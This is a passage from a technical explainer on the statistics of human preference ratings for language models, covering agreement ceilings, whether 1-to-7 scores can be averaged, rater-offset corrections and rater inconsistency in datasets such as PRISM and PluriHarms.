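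Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. If u is the share of unanimous pairs, the agreement rate is u + (1 − u)/2. Setting this equal to 0.726 gives u = 0.452. The best possible model gets all the unanimous pairs right and half of the remaining 54.8%, so the ceiling on accuracy is 0.452 + 0.274 = 0.726, the same as the agreement rate.

No other pattern of disagreement gives a ceiling outside this range. To see why, let d = 2p − 1 be the majority's lead on a pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The agreement rate depends on the average of d², while the ceiling depends on the average of d:

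A = (1 + average of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

For a given average of d², the average lead, d, is highest when all the leads are equal and lowest when every lead is 0 or 1.

| Agreement rate | Ceiling if pairs are unanimous or evenly split | Ceiling if all pairs are equally contested |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 72.6% | 72.6% | 84% |
| 77.3% | 77.3% | 87% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

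InstructGPT's preference models predicted their training raters' choices 72.4% of the time. That could be almost the highest accuracy possible or more than 11 points below it, depending on how the raters' disagreement is spread across the pairs of outputs. A preference model's accuracy means little unless we also know this spread.

The calculation assumes that there are no ties and that raters are independent and exchangeable. If raters discuss a pair before choosing, they will agree more often than they would have separately, and the calculated ceiling will be too high. Exchangeable means that every rater in the pool is equally likely to judge a given pair, and that the model doesn't know who is judging. A model that did know could exceed the ceiling by learning individual raters' tastes. The formula doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's 63%, which is the rate of agreement between two different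 groups.

All of this still works if raters waver. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choice only 68% of the time after three days. When raters waver, p is the probability that a new judgment favours the more popular answer.

### How is disagreement spread in practice?

The research-report and travel studies have nearly identical agreement rates but arrive at very different upper limits for a model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its 71.4% agreement rate as the practical upper limit. Its best model scored 65.7%, and the researchers conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than weaknesses in the model. That conclusion would follow if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others.

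If all pairs were equally contested, the model could be 26 points below the ceiling instead of six. Its task was to predict the majority vote of three experts, which is easier than predicting one expert's choice because an expert who departs from the usual choice is often outvoted. With 71.4% agreement, each expert would pick the more popular report 83% of the time, and the majority would pick it 92% of the time, which would be the ceiling.

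*TripScore* assumes that each pair has a correct verdict and that every planner has the same chance of finding it on every pair. With three options and 71.7% agreement, this gives a ceiling of 83.9%. As a check, the researchers calculated that all three planners should agree on about 59% of pairs under this assumption, which matches what they observed.

The check can't rule out a much lower ceiling, though. Suppose the planners were unanimous on 43% of pairs and flipped coins between the two itineraries on the rest. The ceiling would be only 71.7%, but their agreement rate would still be 71.7%, and all three would agree 57.5% of the time. With 1,468 pairs, chance could easily explain the difference between 57.5% and 59%.

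With two options, three raters can't show whether all pairs are equally contested or whether raters are unanimous on some and evenly split on the rest. At 72.6% agreement between two raters, all three would agree on 58.9% of pairs in either case. The 57.8% of research-report pairs on which all three experts agreed therefore adds almost no information beyond the agreement rate. Agreement did vary by topic, with kappa at 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, so the research-report pairs weren't all equally contested.

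The summarisation study has better evidence, because it compared the majority vote of three raters with a researcher's choice. Taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs had been equally contested, agreement would have risen to about 78%. If the raters had been unanimous on some pairs and chosen at random on the others, voting would have made no difference, because the majority of three random choices is still random.

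The result is much closer to the second case. It implies that the best possible predictor of one person's choice would be right roughly 80% to 83% of the time. This range is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the researchers as members of the same pool as the raters, and the 77% is an estimate from a subset of the data. Still, it suggests that a predictor could have exceeded the 72% agreement rate on those summaries.

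Having more raters per pair helps, but it's easy to overestimate the ceiling by using the same votes twice. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair. It estimates one ceiling at 74.1%, the average share of votes for the more popular design. Each rater's own vote helps decide which design is more popular, which raises this figure. Five people flipping coins would average 68.75% on the same measure, because five votes can't split more evenly than three to two.

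*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, avoids this by dividing each item's raters into two groups. The researchers estimate the ceiling from one group and score the model against the other. If the model scores above the ceiling by more than the margin of error, they take this as a sign of a mistake, such as test data leaking into training, rather than of superhuman performance.

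A preference model can also look much better or worse depending on how many disputed examples the test contains. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar models' open-ended answers are, one preference model's scores had a correlation of 0.246 with human scores across 500 examples, but 0.108 on the 325 examples where people disagreed most.

Having many raters judge the same pairs would show how much disagreement varies from pair to pair. At 72.6% agreement, ten raters would be unanimous on 17% of pairs if all pairs were equally contested, but on 45% if raters always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. Few datasets have ten raters per prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list only one for PRISM and for Anthropic's public preference data. Their own dataset has at least ten raters for each of 2,582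 prompts, choosing among four answers. They generated those answers to reflect different values, so people probably disagree more about them than about two ordinary answers from the same model.

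## Can scores from 1 to 7 be averaged and compared?

Teams usually reduce thousands of 1 to 7 ratings to one average per model, as Ouyang and colleagues did in their chart of InstructGPT's scores. The average is meaningful only if each one-point step represents the same difference in quality, and raters could agree perfectly even if the steps were unequal.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements into levels, including ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show that the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but not whether the gap was one second or one minute. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in what is being measured, so the rise from 10 to 20 °C is as large as the rise from 20 to 30 °C. Stevens also set out rules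 for which statistics suit each level, and these require at least an interval scale for an average.

A 1 to 7 rating is ordinal, because a rater who gives one answer a 6 and another a 5 thinks the first is better. It is an interval scale only if every step represents the same difference in quality. An answer rated 2 might be useless and one rated 3 slightly useful, while answers rated 6 and 7 might differ only by one clumsy sentence.

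Suppose model A scores 5 on all ten prompts in a test, and model B scores 7 on six of them and 2 on the other four. The table shows each model's average if all steps between scores are equal, and if one step counts double, which adds a point to every score above that step.

| Size of the steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 to 7 counts double | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 to 3 counts double | 6.0 | 5.6 |

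The same ratings can produce a tie, a lead for B or a lead for A, depending on how they are summarised. The right choice of summary depends on what people want from the model. Someone collecting story ideas can discard B's four bad answers and keep the six excellent ones, but a company whose customers use the model may find four bad answers in ten unacceptable. Using a win rate still involves this choice, because it puts B ahead with 60% of the comparisons and ignores how badly B loses the other four.

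### Comparisons that survive any numbering

Some comparisons of averages don't depend on how far apart the scores are. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for stochastic dominance before comparing averages. One model dominates another if, for every score on the scale, the share of its answers rated at that score or higher is at least as large as the other model's. Its average is then at least as high whatever numbers are assigned to the scores, provided they stay in the same order.

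Neither A nor B dominates, because A has more answers scoring at least 3 (100% against 60%), while B has more scoring at least 6 (60% against none). If B's four weak answers had scored 5 instead of 2, B would dominate and would rank higher whatever the step sizes.

Schnuerch and colleagues use invented data to illustrate the problem. In their example, 100 Marines and 100 college students rate how often they feel sad, from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, so the students seem sadder. But 30 Marines answer "always", compared with only 20 students. Rank-based tests have the same weakness because they also reduce each group to a typical value. A table of how often each model received each score would let readers check for dominance, although chance can break this pattern in small samples.

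### The dispute about averaging

Many researchers average ordinal ratings, and evidence supports this. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* summarises a review by Geoff Norman, a specialist in medical education research. Norman used real and simulated data to argue that standard tests such as the t test, which compares two averages, work on ordinal data and are generally more robust than tests based on ranks. According to the guide, some experts accept these tests if each group has at least five to ten observations and the data are roughly bell-shaped.

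Large samples help because the average of many ratings follows a bell curve even when the ratings do not. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, also points out that the statistical assumptions behind a test rarely include the level of measurement. These are good reasons to trust a test that finds a difference between two averages, but they don't show that the model with the higher average is better. With 10,000 prompts instead of ten, A and B could still tie at 5.0, and the tie would still depend on the assumption that the steps between scores are equal.

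In practice, averages often lead to the same conclusion as other methods. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had people judge news summaries from five sources, either by scoring them from 1 to 7 or by ranking them. For coherence, scoring and ranking put the sources in the same order, except for two that neither method could reliably separate.

Averaging scores sometimes gives badly wrong results without any warning. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as quantities. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can create false differences, hide real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups.

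Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal data, trace the errors to three causes. The steps may be unequal, the ratings may pile up at one end of the scale, and the underlying opinions may vary more in one group than in the other. The last two can reverse the order of two averages even if all steps are equal. Suppose a rater thinks every answer from one model deserves a 6, and would give half of another model's answers a 4 and the other half a 10 if the scale went that high. The second model would then average 7, but its 10s are recorded as 7s, so its recorded average is (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5, which is below the first model's 6.

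Liddell and Kruschke also show that averaging several questions doesn't solve this. If every question caps ratings at 7, the average is capped too. Comparing averages is most likely to mislead when two models are close in quality and one is more erratic. It is fairly safe to rely on a large gap between two similarly consistent models.

### Do average ratings match what people prefer?

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) uses the economics of choice to examine when ratings can be averaged. It treats a language model as a lottery, because a user's prompt gets one of many possible answers. Economists use "utility" for how much a person values an outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences meet certain conditions choose the lottery with the highest average utility. Ranking models by average rating therefore makes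 sense if raters' preferences meet those conditions and their ratings measure utility.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that both assumptions often fail. They cite a survey of text-generation research in which 31 of 38 papers using Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one justified doing so. Rounding can also reverse the order of two averages. Suppose raters value stories between 0 and 5 and round up to a whole number. A writer whose stories are all worth 3.1 gets an average rating of 4. Another writer, half of whose stories are worth 4 and half 3, gets 3.5. The second writer's stories are better on average, at 3.5 against 3.1, but get the lower rating. Rounding up adds less than one point to any story, so it can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than one point apart.

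The theorem also requires a preference between two lotteries to hold after the same share of a third lottery is mixed into both. Suppose a company prefers one chatbot to another, and neither gives offensive answers. If the same small share of both chatbots' answers became offensive, the company might find both unusable and stop caring which it got. The first chatbot would still have the higher average. Averaging assumes that good answers can make up for offensive ones, which is false for this company.

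Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that raters instead read several outputs from two systems and estimate the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. The researcher averages these estimates over raters and tests whether the result differs from 50%. Each rater privately decides how to weigh a brilliant story against a terrible one, so the researcher doesn't need to set the weights.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the method with 90 crowdworkers, who each read stories written for five prompts by a person and by four sizes of GPT-3. The crowdworkers rated every story on a five-point scale and answered the new question about pairs of writers. The researchers expected each size of GPT-3 to beat the next smaller one. Based on earlier research, they also expected the human writer to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest.

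| Comparison | Expected result | Chance that the first is the better writer | First writer's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-smallest GPT-3 and smallest | First better | 69% | 0.64 |
| Second-largest and second-smallest | First better | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Largest and second-largest | First better | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Human and smallest | First better | 58% | 0.82 |
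| Human and largest | No difference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The new question produced all five expected results, while the ratings produced only two. The ratings still ranked the four models in the expected order. In two of the three failures, the gap was in the expected direction but too small to be significant. In the third, the largest model was rated above the human writer when a tie was expected, but its lead was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The expectation of a tie is also doubtful, because the earlier research tested whether people could tell human stories from machine ones, not which they liked more.

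Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate that their tests had almost perfect power to detect the differences they observed, and conclude that the ratings must have been distorted. That calculation is hard to reconcile with the results, since those differences would have been significant in tests with that much power. The experiment still suggests that asking people to compare whole systems is more sensitive than averaging their ratings of single stories, though it doesn't show which of the theoretical problems was responsible. Comparing whole systems can't replace ratings everywhere, because it doesn't measure how much better one system is or provide judgments of single answers for training a preference model.

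### When different people score different models

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object to averaging scores across raters. On a scale from 0 to 100, one rater might use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. They argue that averages across raters are meaningful only if all raters agree on which possible outputs are best and worst, and on what score each of those two gets. Translators might meet this condition if they first see a correct and an incorrect translation. No such examples exist for stories, because good stories differ so much.

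Even a constant difference in leniency between raters can make identical models appear different. Suppose a lenient rater gives a 6 to answers that a strict rater would give a 4. If the lenient rater scores one model and the strict rater scores the other, the first model leads by two points. Adding more prompts makes this false lead look more certain. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that more data from a skewed AI judge narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

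Adding raters helps, but slowly. If raters' offsets have a standard deviation of one point and a different group of five people scores each model, offsets alone give the difference between the two models' averages a standard deviation of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 points. Two equally good models would often appear at least half a point apart.

The simplest remedy is to have the same person score both models' answers. This cancels the offset but not the rater's taste. If three raters who happen to like long answers score both models, the wordier model will win on every set of prompts they see.

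Steen and Markert simulated studies of summarisers that were equally good on average, scored by raters who differed both in generosity and in which summariser they preferred. A test at the usual 5% level should find a false difference in 5% of such studies. Standard tests that treated every rating as independent produced up to eight times as many, and the problem was worst with few raters. The published studies they surveyed commonly assumed independence, and only 26 of the 95 fully described who had judged what.

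### Ordered-response models

Statisticians can also estimate each rater's offset and the size of the steps from the ratings themselves. An ordered-response model assumes that the rater forms an impression of an answer on a continuous scale, then reports the category it falls into. Six thresholds, τ₁ to τ₆, separate the seven scores. If q is the quality of the answer and u is the rater's leniency, then

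P(score is k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τₖ − q − u)))

The probability of a score of exactly k is the probability of k or lower minus the probability of k − 1 or lower. The logistic function is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares the answer with a threshold instead of with another answer.

Suppose τ₆ is 2 and the answer's quality is 1. An average rater (u = 0) gives a 6 or lower with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and a 7 with probability 0.27. A lenient rater with u = 1 gives a 7 with probability 0.50. The model can therefore attribute some of a lenient rater's 7s to leniency rather than to the answer's quality. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 6 to 7 can be larger than the step from 5 to 6.

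Researchers use several versions of this model. Steen and Markert add terms for each document and for each rater's liking for particular systems. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, use a bell curve instead of the logistic function. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a Rasch model, from the statistics of educational testing, for five-point ratings of summaries:

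log[P(score is k + 1) / P(score is k)] = quality − rater's severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold

The model includes an extra term for the criterion because high marks may be harder to get for one quality, such as accuracy, than for another. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to ratings of hate speech and found that nine language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. Replacing people with AI raters can therefore change the scores even if the texts stay the same.

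Howcroft and Rieser simulated experiments comparing two systems, with three or ten ratings per text, to test whether the more complex ordered-response model detects real differences more often than a model that treats the scores as quantities. It always did, and with 50 texts it was about as powerful as the simpler model with 100. They generated the data from an ordered-response model, which gave that analysis an advantage, but they took the settings from real evaluations of generated text.

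If one group of raters scores only model A and another scores only model B, a gap in scores could come from the models or from the groups. No statistical model, including an ordered-response model, can separate the two without further assumptions. To avoid this problem, a study needs some raters who score both models, or some answers that both groups score.

The model also estimates the thresholds by assuming that impressions follow a particular curve, and a different curve would give different step sizes. The steps describe how raters use the numbers, not how much an improvement is worth to a user, so the company that can't tolerate 2s still has to decide how to weigh them against 7s.

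### Why averages can be stable when raters disagree

Steen and Markert's coherence ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22, so raters agreed little better than chance on individual summaries. Yet the average scores of the five sources were almost perfectly repeatable, with a split-half reliability of 0.96. To calculate this, they randomly divided the ratings into two halves that shared no raters or documents. They computed each source's average in both halves and correlated the two sets of averages, then repeated this 1,000 times.

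The two figures are compatible because alpha measures how well raters agree on a single summary, while split-half reliability measures how consistent the average is across many summaries. The study covered 100 news articles, with five summaries of each, one from each source. Three of the 60 raters scored each summary, so each source received 300 ratings, about 150 in each half.

If a single rating typically differs from its source's average by 1.6 points, because of the summary, the rater's taste or a careless click, then the average of 150 independent ratings typically differs by only 1.6/√150, or 0.13 points. The sources' averages ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so the expected correlation between the halves is roughly 0.66²/(0.66² + 0.13²), or 0.96. Rater offsets also lower alpha, but they hardly affect this correlation, because each rater scored all five sources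 and an offset shifts all five scores by the same amount.

The reliability correlation of 0.96 is high largely because the best and worst sources were far apart. Two of the sources, with averages of 4.33 and 4.17, were not significantly different, so the study could not separate every pair. The high correlation also doesn't make individual scores trustworthy, because someone choosing between two particular summaries, or checking why one answer failed, has only a few ratings to use.

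Ranking was more reliable for coherence, raising alpha to 0.43 and split-half reliability to 0.98. It also took less of the raters' time to reach the same reliability. Scoring was more reliable for repetition, with an alpha of 0.27 compared with 0.18 for ranking, and a split-half reliability of 0.95 compared with 0.91. Most summaries contained little repetition, and most scores were 7. Raters who had to rank these summaries without ties had to invent differences, and some complained that this was difficult. Ranking is therefore a poor choice when many answers are equally good, unless raters can declare ties.

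### Correcting a preference model for each rater

Rater offsets also matter when a preference model predicts people's scores. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied this with PRISM, the source of the South African president example. PRISM contains conversations between language models and 1,500 people from many countries, who scored the models' answers from 0 to 100. It records which ratings came from the same person, along with details such as age, gender, education and political views. Researchers can therefore study how individuals use the scale, which is impossible in datasets that merge everyone's judgments.

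Raj first trained one preference model on everybody's choices, then converted its output into a predicted score for each rater with a straight line:

predicted score = a × preference model's output + b

Here b is the rater's offset, and a is how far the rater spreads scores apart. A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moved each rater's a and b towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

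weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance of the estimate)

Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one person's offset is estimated from their ratings at 12 points above average. If that estimate has a standard error of 10, its weight is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, and the corrected offset is 6 points above average. If more ratings reduce the standard error to 5, the weight is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and the corrected offset is 9.6 points.

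Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by fitting the lines to some of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. The error below is the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses than to small ones.

| Conversion from output to score | Error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines moved towards the average | 23.33 |

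The last method reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for all raters. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, and correcting only the spread reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the preference model's outputs, so most of the improvement comes from knowing how generous each rater is. Predictions were still off by about 23 points, and some of that error must come from differences in taste or raters' inconsistency.

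The correction couldn't improve the preference model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers, which was 68.3% with and without it. Suppose the model's outputs for two answers are 2 and 1. For a rater with a = 10 and b = 40, the predicted scores are 60 and 50. For a more generous rater with a = 5 and b = 70, they are 80 and 75. The first answer scores higher for both raters, because multiplying by a positive a and adding b never changes the order. A negative a would reverse it, but only one of the 1,394 raters had one, and it was barely below zero.

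A rater who prefers the second answer would therefore remain a wrong prediction. Correcting for how people use the scale is useful for forecasting scores, but it is no substitute for learning that people like different things. (Accuracy on people who supplied no training data is a separate question.)

The correction also needs ratings from the rater it is applied to. It was worse than using one line for everybody when Raj had around three ratings per rater, and became better at about five. Demographic information helped little. Of six characteristics, only gender was clearly related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

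Raj found a similar improvement, 9.66%, for ratings of how harmful texts are. But when Raj applied the method to HelpSteer2's coherence scores, grouped by prompt instead of by rater, it made predictions much worse for two of the four preference models tested.

### What scores add to preferences, and what they lose

Scores show when both answers are bad. As long as the raters and instructions stay the same, scores also let a team compare a new model with an old one without putting their answers side by side, whereas a win rate always depends on which model it was measured against.

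The size of the gap between two scores also matters. When the scores come from different people, a large gap usually shows which output is better, but a small one shows very little. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) studied conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot. Each customer rated their conversation from 1 to 5, and experts then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one. When the customers' ratings were one point apart, the experts disagreed with their order 45% of the time, barely better than chance. When the ratings were four points apart, the experts disagreed 16% of the time.

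The pattern was clearer in the HelpSteer2 data, where each rater scored both answers. Wang and colleagues found that the two helpfulness scores differed by three or four points, out of a possible four, in 93.4% of strong preferences. For slight preferences, the most common difference was one point.

Scoring answers separately and then comparing the scores produces many ties. In the human ratings used by *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), an average of 56% of comparisons were tied. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge produced ties in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it scored answers separately, but only 3.9% when it compared them directly. Some ties are genuine, as with the summaries that hardly repeated themselves, but raters may also give the same score to things they don't consider equal. Liang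 and colleagues report that Alexa users who gave several conversations the same score could still put them in a clear order.

Ties become more common as answers approach the top of the scale. In Liang and colleagues' data, customers gave 44% of the 3,608 conversations a 5, the top score. An expert reviewed 50 of these and gave 27 a 4 or less, so the customers' 5s covered a wide range of quality. Once most of a model's answers get the maximum, a better model can't score much higher, although raters may still prefer its answers in a direct comparison.

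Scores can also drift as a rater's standard changes. Liang and colleagues note that scoring requires a rater to keep a constant standard, whereas comparing two conversations only requires the rater to judge those two. A rater who has spent a month reading excellent answers may give a 5 to one that would have earned a 6 at the start. If the team tests its old model in January and its new one in June, this drift will make the new model look worse than it is. Mixing both models' answers in the same session prevents this, but the team then has to collect new ratings for the old model.

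Teams can't recover the missing preferences by subtracting one score from another. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found that the resulting choices were comparatively poor for training a Bradley–Terry preference model. They suspect that people judge an answer differently when they score it alone than when they choose between two. For their main comparison, they therefore trained the Bradley–Terry models on raters' direct choices.

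## Do the ratings measure helpfulness?

The person who rates an answer is usually not the person who wrote the prompt. InstructGPT's raters had to guess what the writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the raters could guess wrong. For example, "Write a story about a wise frog" might come from a parent who wants a bedtime story or from a student of comic fiction. Even if all 40 raters preferred the wittier story, it would still be the wrong one for the parent.

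In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, such as their job and tastes. When the model writing the answers had ordinary instructions about using these facts, people preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the impersonal one in 41.9%. Existing preference models chose the personalised answer much more often. Where people had a strong preference, these models picked the same answer only 58.8% of the time on average, even though they had the same stored facts. The researchers selected pairs in which those facts made a large difference, so the mismatch is probably smaller for ordinary prompts.

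Helpfulness is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer from something else, such as ratings. Several kinds of evidence would show that the inference is sound, which psychologists call construct validity:

- A rater who sees the same answer again gives it about the same score.
- Raters mean the same thing by "helpful".
- Scores don't change with things that make no difference to the user, such as the name of the model.
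- Answers with higher scores do users more good.

Consistency is the easiest of these to test but, as with the bathroom scale that always reads heavy, it proves the least.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, a figure based on only ten participants and 75 pairs. If all the pairs were equally difficult, the formula for agreement between two raters implies that each person picks the answer they usually prefer 80% of the time. These people were judging answers to their own questions, so a misunderstanding about what the user wanted can't explain the inconsistency.

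Choices that people had first marked "much better" held up 73.9% of the time, and those marked "slightly better" held up 58.6% of the time. We would expect this pattern, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance.

People can score more consistently when the question is simpler. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they scored a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point.

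Most rating projects never show a rater the same answer twice. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for near-repeats. PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is, so it can't show whether ratings of helpfulness are stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM in which the same person had rated nearly identical material. In 136 of these (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, roughly as much as one person's scores typically vary between similar items. This rate is uncertain because a wider search in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold, produces 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The same model had written both answers in only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and the answers were identical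 in only 65. In the other 71, raters may have noticed a real difference between the answers.

The 44 exact repeats are the clearest cases, and in some the scores differ widely. One person saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 89, and later 15, to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find).

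Ghafouri and colleagues explain such cases with two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

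| Explanation | Cases | Example from PRISM | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

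Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes are therefore 57% of the inconsistent cases they examined, and the share of non-attitudes among all ratings is unknown. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to classify the cases. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a reasonable preference that would explain the scores. The link they report between small talk and non-attitudes is therefore partly a result of their method.

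Random scores for greetings probably do little damage in training, since few users care which greeting they get. The constructed preferences matter more. Developers want to know whether a model should take sides, and a rater who sees the reply about Kanye West as balanced one day and evasive the next is undecided about that.

### Ratings of harm

PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three such pairs, and 281 cases where one person had scored both prompts in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave a 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and a 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

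A single researcher judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent, and that judgement is open to argument. In one pair, one prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". A careful rater might consider the second more dangerous. Raters as a group also seem to have seen a difference between the reactor prompts, which averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Nearly everyone scored two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives close to zero, and large gaps were much rarer for that pair (5.0%).

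Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the verdict on a prompt. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

An inconsistency value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Raters below the median on this measure scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than raters above it, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers also simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

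In the appendix, the researchers count 17 flipped labels when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent raters do. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure seems to combine the two. Keeping only the more consistent raters would then have flipped about 11% of labels. Dropping half the raters at random would also flip some borderline labels, but the researchers give no figure for that.

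The correlation may also have a simpler explanation than unstable preferences, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores that average 90 can have a standard deviation of at most 30, compared with 50 for scores that average 50.

Suppose a theme contains five prompts, each more dangerous than the last. A strict rater gives all five a 100. A lenient rater scores them 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which have a variance of 200. If random sets of either rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the strict rater's inconsistency is 0 and the lenient rater's is 0.2. The lenient rater counts as less consistent even though they ranked the prompts correctly and never contradicted themselves.

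Dividing by each rater's own variance solves part of this problem, because a rater who scores everything between 80 and 100 has a small variance in both the numerator and the denominator. But it doesn't help with a rater who gives harmless prompts a 0 and every harmful one a 100. Filtering by this measure could therefore replace lenient raters with strict ones, which would flip labels even if nobody's opinions changed. Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which they could test by comparing raters with similar average scores or by having people rate the same prompts again.

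None of this filtering involved ratings of helpfulness, where it's unclear whether the less consistent raters lean in any direction at all.

### Does inconsistency matter for training?

Random inconsistency averages out in a large dataset. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, the split-half reliability of people's overall preferences was about 0.97. But as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, averaging can't remove errors that are in the same direction. They cite the harm results as an example, though it is a weak one if the limited room at the top of the scale produced the correlation.

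Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy for an unreliable rating depends on its cause. A random score for a greeting contains nothing worth learning, so the developer should discard it. A judgment that changes with the wording of the question contains some information, so the developer needs to ask a better question. Developers could also add terms for unreliable raters or ambiguous prompts to a preference model, but a model with a single allowance for noise would treat both cases alike.

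Carelessness may explain some of the inconsistencies in the ratings. One rater gave a 91 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, and it's hard to see what else could explain that. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and content of prompts, which we wouldn't expect from carelessness alone, and that they persist among people who pass attention checks. But people who pass a check can still skim the next item.

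Testing whether raters are consistent doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. In a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They say they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering would improve a preference model.

### What raters mean by "helpful"

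Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a user writes that their landlord won't return a deposit, the first rater might prefer an explanation of the law, the second sympathy, and the third a draft letter to the landlord. Averaging their scores would combine measurements of three different things. A repeat test might not reveal this, because each rater could give exactly the same scores a month later.

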